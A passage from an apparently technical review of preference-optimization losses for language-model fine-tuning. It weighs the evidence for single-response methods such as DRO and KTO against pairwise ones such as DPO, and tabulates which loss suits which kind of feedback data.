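The result is weaker evidence against DRO, because DRO has a value network to account for differences between prompts. Most of the pointwise losses in the study have a fixed threshold of zero, so the policy has to account for those differences itself. The experiments don't show whether the value network does this well enough for DRO to match the pairwise losses.

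### Matching the loss to the data

None of these comparisons used people's votes on single responses from ordinary use. Ethayarajh and colleagues and Gorbatovski and colleagues took preference pairs and applied single-response losses to the two responses in each pair. Matrenok and colleagues scored chat responses with a reward model and programs with test cases, while Ji and colleagues checked mathematical answers automatically. In the first two studies, the single-response methods had no more data than DPO, although the main argument for these methods is that single scores are more abundant than preference pairs.

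The choices in the following table therefore rest partly on the algebra and partly on tests with other kinds of data.

| What the developer has | Suitable loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt with a numerical score | DRO with a value network | The network may memorise scores, and nobody has tested this case |
| One response per prompt with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | KTO, or BCO if some topics get far more thumbs-ups than others | KTO's threshold ignores the prompt, and BCO's weights can become extreme |
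| One response per prompt and a way to score new ones | QRPO | Ranks discard distances, and the reference policy must write extra responses |
| Two responses per prompt and a label for the better one | DPO or IPO | Both responses can become less likely |
| Two responses per prompt with comparable numerical scores | REBEL, with DPO as a baseline | DPO did as well or better in most tests |
| Several scored responses per prompt | Variance of u within each prompt, as in Contrastive Policy Gradient | The level of the scores has no effect |
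| Several solutions per problem, marked right or wrong | DPO on right–wrong pairs, or DRO | Problems with only right or only wrong solutions provide no pairs |
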